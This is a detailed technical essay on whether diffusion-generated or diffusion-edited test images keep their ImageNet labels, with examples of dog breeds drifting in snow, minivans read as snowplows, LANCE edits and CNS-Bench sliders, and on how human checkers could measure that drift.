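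Their easiest version can be used to check this, because the test dachshunds are again in snow, but this time the corgis were in snow during training. A classifier that relies on the background should now call the dachshunds corgis. If the dachshunds really look like Labradors, it should still call them Labradors. Lynch and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, but anyone with the dataset could make it.

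Wrong labels can't easily explain most of the errors in that easiest version. A ResNet-50 scored 77.49% on it with ordinary training and 89.66% with CORAL, a training method that makes the network's features more alike across environments. The images and labels were the same both times, so the 12-point gain almost certainly came from better recognition. Drift could still account for some of the remaining 10 points of error.

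Researchers still use these pictures. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cuts out the dogs and places them on backgrounds chosen without regard to breed, keeping each dog's pixels, size and pose. A study of drift would need to separate the dog from its scene in this way. If a classifier labeled the dogs from the snow pictures as Labradors even on a beach, the generator would be the most likely cause of the drift. But the procedure searches only for "dog" and "animal", so a dog with the wrong breed label keeps that label on its new background.

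### Wolves, foxes and cats

Wolves and foxes should be especially prone to drift in snow, because some of their ImageNet classes differ mainly in colour. A timber wolf generated with a pale or snow-covered coat may look like a white wolf. The evidence is thin, however, because Vendrow and colleagues give no rate for their mismatched wolves, and Wiles and colleagues report no results for wolves or foxes.

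*Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions* (Mofayezi and Medghalchi, 2023) used null-text inversion, the same technique as LANCE, to edit real photographs of animals with prompts such as "a [class] in the snow" and "a [class] on ice". In a test on 100 photographs from ten animal classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% with weather edits, such as snow, ice, fog and rain, and also to 68% with changes of context, such as a desert or the surface of Mars.

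Mofayezi and Medghalchi present the method's lack of manual labelling as an advantage. They say that a failed edit doesn't damage the picture or turn it into a different one, but they report no test of this. With 100 photographs, each one counts for a percentage point. ConvNeXt-B, a stronger classifier, lost only seven points to the weather edits, so edits that changed the species in seven photographs could account for its whole drop.

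They also edited the animals' colour, using the prompt "a [colour] [class]". A colour edit may be harmless for an elephant, but "a white timber wolf" is close to a request for another ImageNet class, white wolf. ResNet-50 scored 60% on these pictures. Without looking at the animals, it is impossible to separate the effect of colour on the classifier from the effect of changed labels.

The nearest parallel to a retriever in snow is a Persian cat in snow. Wiles and colleagues generated images of Persian cats and counted a failure when ResNet-50's top three predictions included neither the right class nor a closely related one. The failure rate was 0.11% with no scene, 0.64% with a green background, and 8.15% when the cat was walking in the snow.

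The classifier labelled only 0.016% of the snow pictures as snow leopards, and Wiles and colleagues don't list its other answers. Without a scene, 87.3% of the failures were labelled as lynxes. The 8.15% could therefore include cats that had become more like lynxes, as well as ordinary Persian cats that the snow made hard to recognise. Wiles and colleagues were looking for serious errors, so they ignored confusions between classes with the same WordNet parent. Their figure leaves out changes to a tabby or a Siamese, so it doesn't show the breed-to-breed drift that matters most here.

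### Birds, insects and other species

For some pairs of classes, Wiles and colleagues also tested the same descriptions on photographs from a web search, which gives a rough check for drift. If generated robins in flight are still robins, a classifier should mistake them for hummingbirds about as often as it does real robins in flight. A much higher rate on the generated pictures would suggest that the generator had changed the bird.

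| Class and added description | Wrong answer | Generated, class only | Generated, with description | Web photos, class only | Web photos, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | Agama (another lizard) | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
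| Lighter, with a flame | Candle | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The robin and the chameleon pass this test. The classifier mistakes real flying robins for hummingbirds at least as often as it does generated ones, so we need not suppose that Imagen drew hummingbirds. The lighter is more suspicious, because the classifier called 41.67% of the generated lighters candles but only 2.63% of those in web photographs. Perhaps Imagen drew candles, or lighters with unusually candle-like flames.

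The comparison is approximate. The figures for web photographs are averages across five networks on the first 100 search results, which Wiles and colleagues downloaded automatically, so some may not show the right object. They also selected descriptions that had caused many errors on generated pictures, which tends to exaggerate the rates for those pictures, but probably not by a factor of sixteen.

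The fly is a better test because Wiles and colleagues tried it with several generators and classifiers. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the share of Imagen's flies that ResNet-50 called bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%. If those pictures had really shown bees, a better classifier should have called them bees too. A stronger network, ViT-B/8, did so for only 0.0027%. Most of ResNet-50's errors on these pictures therefore seem to be genuine. (The argument isn't watertight, since a picture of a bee didn't count as a failure if "fly" was among the classifier's top three answers.)

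In pictures from DALL·E 2, another generator, the classifier labeled none of the 30 flies with no scene as bees, but it labeled nine of the 30 flies on flowers as bees. In photographs from a web search, the number rose only from zero to two. With Stable Diffusion, errors of any kind on flies rose only from one to two. It looks as if DALL·E 2 made flies on flowers more like bees, or simply drew bees, but someone would have to count the wings to be sure. Thirty pictures are also too few for a reliable rate.

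Appearance can also change without changing the class. Wiles and colleagues looked at 100 generated images of crayfish and found a blue one in 9% of them, whereas about 1 in 10,000 real crayfish are blue. A blue crayfish is still a crayfish, so this is a confounding shift. If two species differed mainly in colour, the same bias would produce label drift.

### Vehicles

The vehicle experiments are more relevant because they test confusions between similar classes across many scenes. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched for descriptions of minivans that produce images a classifier labels "snowplow", "pickup" or "police van". They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, chosen to include every combination of values for any three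 features.

Before this search, they checked how well Stable Diffusion followed prompts with several requirements. They generated 40,000 pictures of cars in five colours, five settings (forest, desert, city, mountain and beach) and four body types (van, SUV, sedan and cabriolet), then used CLIP to identify the colour, setting and body type in each. CLIP's labels matched the prompt on all three in about 89% of the pictures, and in at least 85% for every combination.

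The body type must have matched at least as often as all three features together, so the generator drew the wrong body type, as measured by CLIP, in at most 11% of the pictures overall and at most 15% for any combination of colour, setting and type. The true figures could be much lower, since a wrong colour or background would also count as a mismatch. CLIP also makes mistakes, and its ability to tell a van from a cabriolet is little evidence of how well it would separate two breeds of husky.

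One of the strongest descriptions in the minivan search was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older classifier, classified 25% of these pictures as snowplows. Metzen and colleagues suggest this is because snowplows appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do and are more often orange, and because a rear view hides a snowplow's front blade. Changing only one feature didn't mislead ViT-B/16, a stronger network, but it classified 300 out of 1,000 minivans as snowplows when all the features were combined.

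Because the blade is hidden from behind, the minivan label may no longer have been right, or may have been impossible to verify from that angle. Metzen and colleagues respond that ConvNeXt-B classified only 1% of the same images as snowplows. This is good evidence that most of them still show minivans, because a minivan and a snowplow differ in several ways besides the blade. The check would be less reliable for two similar breeds, since a second classifier might make the same mistakes as the first, or might repeat the nominal label because it also relies on the scene.

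They also used CLIP to search for real photographs that matched the description, and found 16 after checking the results by hand. The classifiers each called between six and eight of these snowplows, so the confusion also occurs in real photographs. Surprisingly, ConvNeXt-B was wrong about six of them after doing so well on the generated images. Perhaps the generated minivans were unusually clear examples, but it is hard to say more from only 16 photographs.

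Metzen and colleagues take two precautions against pictures of the wrong class. They multiply the encoding of the word "minivan" in the prompt by 1.5, which makes the generator draw the vehicle more reliably. A larger weight damages the picture. They also judge each description by the median confidence over 16 pictures instead of the average, so a few wrong vehicles have little effect on the result.

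The median fails once most of the pictures show the wrong class. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then report an error when the classifier is right, and that detecting this reliably requires a person or another source of correct labels. They saw no sign of the problem with minivans. A scene strongly linked to one breed could be harder, but they didn't test any breeds.

Wiles and colleagues found a similar error with jeeps. ResNet-50 classified 0.30% of generated jeeps as snowplows, and 17.86% when the jeep was parked in snow. For web photographs of jeeps, the rate was 5.84% when the search didn't include snow and higher when it did. Some of those photographs may have shown a jeep with a plow attached, in which case both labels would be reasonable.

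### Everyday objects

Some benchmarks avoid most of the breed problem through their choice of classes. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that workers photographed in unusual positions and settings. The classes include backpacks, benches and ladles but no dogs. *ImageNet-D* uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw each object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

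A large CLIP model gave the nominal label to 95.79% of the pictures with changed backgrounds, but scored only 74.64% on ImageNet photographs. If CLIP's labels are reliable, not much more than 4% of the pictures can clearly show another class. Household objects therefore seem to mostly keep their class when the scene changes, even in odd scenes such as a bench in a swimming pool.

The published benchmark gives a much worse impression because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that all four classifiers got wrong. This selection concentrates any label errors, so human checking was essential. Graduate students checked the pictures first, and then ten paid workers judged each image. Zhang and colleagues report 91.09% agreement on a sample but don't say how many pictures the checkers removed.

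The resulting set has 4,835 pictures, 3,764 of them with changed backgrounds. ResNet-101 scored 12.38% on those, against 67.66% on ImageNet. The 55-point gap reflects how hard the selected pictures are and doesn't measure how much a typical change of background lowers accuracy.

For each picture, the workers said whether they could recognise the object and whether it could serve as the object named by the label. The second question is sensible for a chair made of an unusual material. It is less helpful for similar tools, since one kind of bowl can often do the job of another. It does not apply to dog breeds such as the golden retriever, so a breed version of this benchmark would need a different test.

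Everyday objects can still drift. Vendrow and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's arch bridges have different columns from ImageNet's. ImageNet also has classes for viaducts and suspension bridges, so a difference in structure could move an image into another class. Vendrow and colleagues don't report a rate for this either.

Some of Wiles and colleagues' cases involve even larger changes. ResNet-50 classified 4.59% of generated feather boas as Maltese dogs, and 41.67% when the prompt added "it is white and fluffy". Wiles and colleagues list this case under "hallucinations", which suggests that the generator had drawn a dog. They also show a picture for "saltshaker" with a slice of lemon but no visible saltshaker. In both cases, a description added to the prompt seems to have displaced the object, and an added scene could have the same effect.

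### Generated pictures as training data

Researchers who generate pictures to train fine-grained classifiers face the same problem. If a picture labelled "golden retriever" shows a husky, the classifier learns from a wrong label.

ALIA, a method by Dunlap and colleagues, makes new training pictures by changing the scene of existing ones. According to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), a captioning model describes sample pictures from the setting of interest, and GPT-4 condenses the captions into a list of scenes, with instructions to leave out anything about the class. This instruction keeps the names of other species out of the scene descriptions, but it can't remove an association that the generator has learned between "snow" and a species. ALIA also doesn't revise its prompts based on the pictures they produce, so a scene that repeatedly results in the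 wrong bird stays on the list.

*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds by 7% over other augmentation methods. This gain is not evidence that ALIA preserves species, because Waterbirds has only two labels, waterbird and landbird. If the generator turned one kind of sparrow into another, the label would still be correct.

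*Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) presents SaSPA, which tries to preserve an object's structure and identity as the scene changes, and filters the images it generates, partly by confidence. Preserving structure should help most with classes that differ in outline, such as aircraft models, and less with dog breeds that differ in coat and markings.

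Zhang and colleagues report figures for a simple filter of this kind. They continued training a ResNet-18 on the generated pictures that their classifiers had labelled correctly. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs.

| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
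| Generated, correctly classified | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The gain on ObjectNet is the most informative, because ObjectNet's images are real photographs whose labels don't depend on a generator. Most of the generated pictures must have had useful labels, but a classifier can learn from a set with some wrong labels as long as the right ones outnumber them. If ten out of 100 pictures labelled "golden retriever" don't show retrievers, they may do little harm in training but would distort the score in a test set.

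A gain on generated test pictures is even weaker evidence. Wiles and colleagues collected generated pictures that a vision transformer got wrong and added 80% of them to its training data. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 5.60% to 88.11%, while its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (82.57% before, 82.11% after). The classifier may have learned to recognise objects in unusual scenes. But if the generator made the same labelling mistake throughout, the classifier could also have scored well by learning that mistake. For example, if the generator drew huskies when asked for golden retrievers in snow, the classifier would be marked correct for calling those huskies golden retrievers.

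### How far the results apply to newer generators

The generators behind these results date from 2022, so their error rates shouldn't be used for a current model. Later releases are also not always better. When Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a classifier and tried to find them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two later releases of version 2. They think version 1.5 followed the prompts more faithfully and more often gave each object the right attributes.

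The association between a scene and a breed is more likely to carry over to newer generators than any particular drift rate, because they learn from similar photographs and captions. Better models should be less likely to generate the wrong breed when the prompt names one, but that doesn't help when the prompt doesn't specify a breed.

This distinction matters for image editors that work from a photograph and an instruction. If a tester uploads a picture of a golden retriever and writes "put this dog in the snow", the instruction doesn't name the breed, so the editor has to take it from the photograph. That does no harm if the editor copies the dog accurately, but if it redraws the dog, it could draw a husky, much as a model could when given the prompt "a dog in the snow".

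Tür and colleagues' hand check of recent Google generators doesn't show how often a new scene changes a dog's breed, because it didn't test breeds. A tester can measure this for her own image editor by running each photograph twice, once with "put this dog in the snow" and once with "put this golden retriever in the snow". If naming the breed produces fewer huskies, the editor was using the prompt as well as the photograph to determine the breed.

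## What people see when they check edited images

Prabhu and colleagues asked people whether the original labels still fit pictures edited by LANCE, their program that edits photographs by editing their captions. On average, people found the original label plausible 95% of the time, and the researchers conclude that accidental label changes are too rare to matter much. But they tested only 50 pictures, and most of the classes are much easier to tell apart than dog breeds.

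### How LANCE makes and scores its pictures

LANCE starts from 750 validation photographs, 50 from each of 15 ImageNet classes. The classes come from Hard ImageNet, a collection of classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. They include balance beam, hockey puck, seat belt, ski, patio, miniskirt, howler monkey and dog sled.

LANCE uses BLIP-2 to caption images and LLaMA-7B to edit the captions. The edits can change the subject, the object, an adjective, the background (including the weather) or the medium, for example from a photo to a painting. Prabhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 600 edits from GPT-3.5. One example in their instructions to GPT-3.5 changes the background from rain to snow in a caption about a man walking a dog, and the caption doesn't give the dog's breed.

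Stable Diffusion 1.4 redrew the photographs and the program filtered the results, leaving 781 edited pictures. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on these and on three comparison sets.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Rebuilt, same caption | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
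| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |

The rebuilt pictures keep the original scene, so they can't reveal drift caused by a new one. The pictures with a random word changed are a closer comparison. Their Fréchet inception distance from the originals is 51.6, close to the 55.4 for LANCE's own pictures and far above the 13.6 for the rebuilt ones. ResNet-50 loses only about one point on them, so redrawing a picture to fit a new caption doesn't by itself explain its drop on LANCE. For CLIP, though, random changes account for 6.1 of the 8.0 points it loses on LANCE. Prabhu and colleagues didn't ask people to check the labels of these pictures, so we can't tell from them how much drift contributes to the drops.

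### What the automatic checks can miss

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE's caption check on 500 caption edits that they had labelled by hand. It caught 98.4% of the edits that would have changed the class, including all such background edits. But the check uses only the captions, so it can't catch a change of breed in the edited image.

The check on the finished picture uses CLIP to measure whether the picture and the caption changed in the same direction. Prabhu and colleagues list a threshold of 0.2 for it. (Their printed formula subtracts the cosine from 1, but the check makes sense only if 0.2 is the minimum for the cosine itself.) This is a loose requirement. We can split the change in the picture's encoding into a part that points the same way as the change of caption and a part at right angles to it. At a cosine of 0.2, the part at right angles is

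√(1 − 0.2²) / 0.2 ≈ 4.9

times as large. A picture could therefore pass even if most of the change in its encoding had nothing to do with snow. A much stricter threshold probably wouldn't work, because CLIP's encodings of pictures and text don't line up closely even for good edits. A husky in the snow can also meet the requirement that the picture fit the new caption better than the old one, since only the new caption mentions snow.

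Prabhu and colleagues found unrequested changes in pictures that had passed these checks. An edit that turned a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular. Another turned people into athletes and also changed their apparent race. In a picture labelled "miniskirt", an edit that made the woman middle-aged also changed her clothes. The generator seems to have added features associated with the new word, much as it might add husky features to a dog in snow. However, all three edits changed the person in the caption, while a context edit changes only the scene.

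In another example, the caption omits the class name even though the captioning model was given it. The photograph is labelled "howler monkey", but its caption mentions only a black monkey in a tree with green leaves. After LANCE makes the leaves orange, the classifier's prediction changes from howler monkey to gorilla. Prabhu and colleagues attribute this to the colour of the background, which may be right. But the new caption would also fit other black monkeys, so the edit could have changed the animal too, and someone should check this before accepting their explanation.

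### What the respondents saw

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge a random sample of 50 edited pictures, ten for each type of edit. The respondents rated how realistic each picture looked, how well it carried out the edit and whether all the changes served that edit. They also said whether the original label was still plausible and whether anything in the picture was objectionable.

| What the edit changes | Example | Success of the edit (1–5) | Original label still plausible |
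|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Huskies become schnauzers | 3.8 | 97% ± 4 |
| Object | Benches become bicycles | 3.6 | 94% ± 6 |
| Adjective | A silver buckle becomes gold | 4.1 | 99% ± 0 |
| Background | The weather turns misty | 3.3 | 93% ± 9 |
| Medium | A photo becomes a sculpture | 3.7 | 93% ± 9 |
| All types | | 3.7 | 95% ± 4 |

Background edits scored lowest for success, which Prabhu and colleagues attribute to the program sometimes altering the wrong part of the picture. These edits also tied for the lowest label consistency, even though the caption check caught every bad background edit in its own test. The labels were therefore probably lost when the generator drew the picture, not when the language model edited the caption. Background edits also had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence. The edits that appear to hurt classifiers most may thus be among those that most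 often change the label, although ten pictures of each type are too few to be sure.

The 95% is an average of yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't mean that 5% of the pictures had the wrong label. If all 15 people judged all 50 pictures, they gave 750 answers, of which about 38 were "no". Those could come from two or three pictures that nearly everyone rejected, or from 38 pictures that got one "no" each. In the second case, a majority vote would find no label changes.

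### How much of the drop could be label change

Prabhu and colleagues claim that label changes are too rare to matter much. We can test this claim using their published figures, though they don't make the following calculation.

If 5% of the edited pictures have drifted and ResNet-50 never gives the nominal label for them, its accuracy on the other 95% is 74.01 / 0.95 = 77.9%. Drift then accounts for 0.05 × 77.9 = 3.9 points of the 5.85-point drop, and the real loss is about 2 points. If ResNet-50 instead gives the nominal label equally often on drifted and valid pictures, drift accounts for none of the drop.

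| Classifier | Drop in points | Most that 5% drift could add, up to the whole drop | Drift share that could explain the whole drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.9 | 7.3% |
| ViT-B | 6.42 | 4.2 | 7.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 | 4.2 | 5.0% |
| CLIP | 7.98 | 2.5 | 14.2% |

At the upper limit, label changes account for two-thirds of the drop for ResNet-50 and all of it for ConvNeXt. Because the drop is so small, a low rate of drift isn't enough to support Prabhu and colleagues' claim.

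The real contribution is probably well below the limit. Classifiers tend to recognise Hard ImageNet classes by their surroundings, so they may keep predicting the old label after the object has gone. If an edit removes the balance beam but leaves the gymnast and the gym, ResNet-50 might still predict "balance beam", and the scoring script would count that as correct. But in one of Prabhu and colleagues' own examples of a failure, an edit turns a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", and a good classifier's prediction would change. ResNet-50's predictions on the pictures that the respondents rejected would help to settle how large the contribution is.

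The 5% is also very uncertain. If two or three of the 50 pictures had drifted, the true rate could be from about 1% to 15%. If none of the ten background edits had drifted, the true rate for background edits could still be as high as 26%.

The accuracy drop also has a margin of error. The percentages for the edited pictures match whole numbers of pictures out of 781. Those for the originals can't come from 750 photographs but all fit 576, so the baseline probably leaves some photographs out. If we treat the two sets as independent samples of 781 and 576, the margin on ResNet-50's drop is about 4.5 points either way. But one set contains edited versions of photographs in the other, so comparing the same photographs before and after editing should give a more precise figure.

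### Why 95% doesn't apply to breeds

Most of LANCE's classes have no close siblings, so anyone can see whether a picture still contains a hockey puck or a pair of sunglasses. Howler monkey is the only animal among the classes Prabhu and colleagues discuss, and they don't report its label consistency separately.

The answers also depend on how the question was asked. Respondents saw the original label, both captions and the original photograph, and had to decide whether the label was "still plausible". Someone who reads "golden retriever" and then sees a yellowish dog with pricked ears in the snow may well find the label plausible, but might have said "husky mix" if asked to name the breed without any prompting.

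Some of the edits change a dog's breed on purpose. In Prabhu and colleagues' "dog sled" example, the label is still correct after other breeds replace the huskies, so high label consistency on such images is not evidence that the program preserves breeds.

ResNet-50's answers to these edits are less clearly wrong than they look. When the sled dogs are Pomeranians, its top three answers are Pomeranian, keeshond and Chihuahua. Pomeranian is an ImageNet class and the picture shows Pomeranians, so that answer would be correct if the scoring accepted any class in the picture, as *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) does. When the dogs are labradoodles, the top three are Irish terrier, Irish wolfhound and Ibizan hound, which would be wrong even then. Both changes of breed push "dog sled" out of the top three, so the classifier depends on the breed, but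 only the labradoodle picture shows it misidentifying what is there.

### How well people recognise ImageNet's breeds

Asking people to identify the breed would be a stricter test, but people find it hard. Shankar and colleagues compared classifiers with five human labellers, all researchers on the project, on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 1,000 from ImageNet-v2. The labellers practised on sets of dogs and terriers with immediate feedback. They also consulted American Kennel Club material and a judge with 20 years' experience of dog shows. During the test they could look at 100 training photographs of each class and a guide they had written.

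Shankar and colleagues report accuracy for all classes and for all classes except the 118 dog breeds. The photographs were spread evenly over the classes, so we can work out an approximate figure for dogs alone:

dog accuracy ≈ (overall accuracy − 0.882 × accuracy without dogs) / 0.118

| | All classes | Without dogs | Dogs only (our estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 75% |
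| Human B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 78% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 80% |
| Human D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 84% |
| Human E | 97.2% | 98.7% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 79% |
| FixResNeXt, the best classifier | 95.5% | 96.0% | 92% |

The trained labellers seem to have mislabelled about one dog photograph in five, compared with about one in 33 of the other photographs. Each estimate for dogs is based on about 118 photographs and has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. ResNet-50 did about as well as the average labeller on dogs, but much worse on everything else. A human check of this quality would be a poor standard for judging whether ResNet-50 had named the right breed.

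All five labellers also got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of which showed dogs. Adding more labellers with the same training therefore won't correct every mistake.

The labellers had to choose from 1,000 classes, which is harder than a typical check for drift. A checker who only has to separate golden retrievers from huskies should do much better, though a narrower question can still be hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) describes a test in which paid workers answered yes-or-no questions about dog photographs that a classifier had got wrong. With a standard form that gave a breed name, a description and a link to an image search, the workers were wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better form reduced their error rate to 23.8% and more than doubled their speed.

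Suppose workers make mistakes 24% of the time on 1,000 pictures labelled "malamute", 100 of which show Siberian huskies. They would correctly reject 76 of the huskies and wrongly reject 216 of the 900 malamutes. A tester who counted every rejection as drift would report 29% drift instead of 10%. This example is pessimistic, because most edited dogs would be easier to identify than the photographs in that study, but it shows that poor checkers can exaggerate drift as well as miss it.

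### How far to trust the original labels

A breed check also needs reliable reference photographs. Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels good because many come from descriptions that the dogs' owners wrote on the photo-sharing site Flickr. An owner usually knows a dog's breed even when the picture doesn't make it clear. A generated dog has no owner or pedigree, so its appearance is the only evidence of its breed.

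Labels for wild animals are worse. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) report in *Bugs in the Data* that 12.3% of the images in ImageNet's 269 wildlife classes are mislabeled. The rate is 15.5% for classes that name a single species and 9.2% for broader ones. In 16 classes, at least half of the images are mislabeled. These figures are relevant to a test that edits images of wolves or foxes, but they don't give an error rate for dog breeds.

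The closest figure that includes dogs comes from Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They left out most of the hard wildlife classes but kept the dog breeds. Their new labels didn't include the original label for 9.6% of the images, and another 4.3% showed no ImageNet class. They don't give a separate rate for dogs, and many of the errors must involve objects.

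Careful relabelling leaves errors too. Kisel and colleagues rechecked images where relabelling had replaced the original label and GPT-4o disagreed with the new one. In about half of these cases, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. In an earlier study of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues compared several relabelling projects. They found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one project, but only 33% of the full set had labels on which all the reviewers agreed.

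Ordinary annotators seldom reject a label outright. When Tsipras and colleagues showed people 10,000 ImageNet images, at least one person selected the original label for all but 150 of them (1.5%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12.3% for wildlife, because the images differ and a single vote was enough to keep a label. But it is consistent with people without special knowledge accepting a label that looks roughly right.

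*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) combined the judgements of five raters and, for animals, counted the original label as a sixth. That is reasonable for photographs, because the original label may reflect knowledge that the raters lack. Doing the same for edited pictures would hide some of the drift, because the nominal label reflects only what the dog was before the edit.

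### What to ask about a breed, and whom to ask

The checkers should name the breed without seeing the nominal label or the caption. A list of possible answers makes the task manageable, but it has to contain the breeds that the dog might have turned into. A checker who has to choose between "golden retriever", "teapot" and "minivan" will find almost no drift. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's answers matched the original labels 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, 90.7% when they were classes that a classifier often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes.

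For a golden retriever in the snow, the list might contain golden retriever, Labrador, Siberian husky, malamute and Eskimo dog, along with "another breed", "a mixture", "no dog" and "can't tell". "Can't tell" is important because people who are forced to choose when unsure will get some labels wrong. The expert who relabelled the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues marked 30% of the mink images as ambiguous. "A mixture" would cover dogs with features of more than one breed, which a partial drift is likely to produce.

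The tester should also hide the scene by cutting the dogs out of the background, as we suggested earlier. Kisel and colleagues warn of a similar bias with ferrets, which annotators may label by their surroundings because domestic ferrets usually appear in homes or with people.

Dog-show judges, breeders and kennel club members are the obvious people to ask about similar breeds. A tester who can't find enough of them can train other people with immediate feedback, as Shankar and colleagues did, but this will probably take time. Shankar's three original annotators had already spent months on the images, yet after further training the team revised the labels of 239 of the 2,000 test photographs. They attribute the revisions to a better knowledge of fine distinctions.

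Whoever does the checking, the tester should mix in unedited photographs of known breeds, including the original photographs of the edited dogs. These show how often the checkers are wrong. If they make mistakes at the same rate *e* in both directions on a yes-or-no question, then

true drift share = (share rejected − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

In the malamute example, this gives (0.292 − 0.24) / 0.52 = 10%, which is correct. The formula gives the overall share of pictures that drifted but doesn't identify them, so a tester who wants to remove them and rescore the rest still needs good checkers. It also assumes that edited dogs are as easy to judge as real ones.

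Expertise is a bigger obstacle than the number of pictures. To estimate a drift share of about 5% to within two percentage points, a tester needs around 460 randomly chosen pictures. Shankar and colleagues' labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph, and at that pace 460 pictures would take each checker a little over three hours. Dogs take longer, and Russakovsky and colleagues found that some fine-grained breeds needed several minutes of concentrated effort. Prabhu and colleagues looked through all 781 of their pictures by hand, but they were checking for offensive content, and they removed eight more pictures for that reason.

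A tester without access to experts can choose breeds that are easier to tell apart. Most people can learn to tell a golden retriever from a husky in a few minutes, so a first study could edit images of golden retrievers, dachshunds and pugs to put them in snow, then count how many turn into anything else. The study would miss changes between similar breeds, such as a malamute becoming a Siberian husky, but it would give a usable drift rate for the breeds it covered.

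## Labelled image series and the automatic filters tested on them

Checking every edited picture by hand takes too long for a large benchmark, so many testers use a program to remove the bad ones. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench this way and had people label about 2,700 of the harder pictures to test the program. These labels show how often generated objects stop being recognisable as snow in the pictures gets heavier. However, they cover a mixture of classes and don't give a rate for one breed turning into another.

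### Raising the snow in steps

CNS-Bench has 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Eight are styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, with class tokens in place of the class names. For every combination of class and change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a *slider*, a small set of extra weights that they add to the generator's own:

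weights used = original weights + *s* × slider weights

At *s* = 0, the generator produces an image of the class with no added snow. Raising *s* from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with the same starting noise, gives six versions of the image with increasing amounts of snow.

The snow slider for golden retrievers learns from two prompts, one for the plain class and one for the class in heavy snow. Training adjusts the extra weights so that the plain prompt also produces pictures that would be likely under the snowy one:

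P_new(picture | class) ∝ P(picture | class) × P(picture | class in snow)^η

where η is a fixed weight. The slider therefore learns everything the generator associates with a golden retriever in heavy snow. This is partly deliberate, because Dünkel and colleagues want each slider to include the confounders that come with a change in the real world. But if the generator gives its snowy retrievers thicker, greyer coats, the slider will add the coat along with the snow.

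The slider is on only for the last 75% of the denoising steps, which keeps the layout roughly the same. By Huberman and colleagues' estimate of the timing, an animal's shape and pose are set by then but its finer details are not, so the slider is active while the generator produces the fur and face, where breeds differ most.

The slider's steps are also uneven. Raising it by 0.5 moved the picture closer to the requested change, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. Adding the difference between two text encodings, as Byun and colleagues did with their camel, was even less reliable. Dünkel and colleagues found that it failed for some classes and sometimes rearranged the picture.

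### Labelling 24,000 pictures

To test their filters, Dünkel and colleagues generated 4,000 series of six pictures, 24,000 in total. Each series shows one change (snow or cartoon style) at six severities, and each change was applied to 20 starting points for each of 100 classes. They removed every series whose unchanged picture matched its class name poorly or was mislabelled by a classifier, which left 2,966 series, or about 17,800 pictures.

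They then accepted the easy pictures without showing them to anyone. A picture counted as easy if it passed three tests:

- A classifier built on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, gave the right class.
- At least one of three other classifiers (ResNet-50, DeiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16) agreed.
- CLIP matched the picture to the class name about as well as it matches most ImageNet photographs to theirs.

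This accepted 15,059 pictures. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining 2,737, with two students marking each picture as "class", "partly class" or "not class". A picture was out of class if either student chose "not class". Otherwise, it was in class if at least one student chose "class". Pictures that both students marked "partly class" went into a middle group, which did not count as in class either.

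| Severity | Accepted automatically | Accepted by people | Total in class | Loss since severity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,966 | 0 | 2,966 | |
| 0.5 | 2,929 | 26 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 2,813 | 93 | 2,906 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2,479 | 261 | 2,740 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 2,143 | 355 | 2,498 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 1,729 | 381 | 2,110 | 29% |

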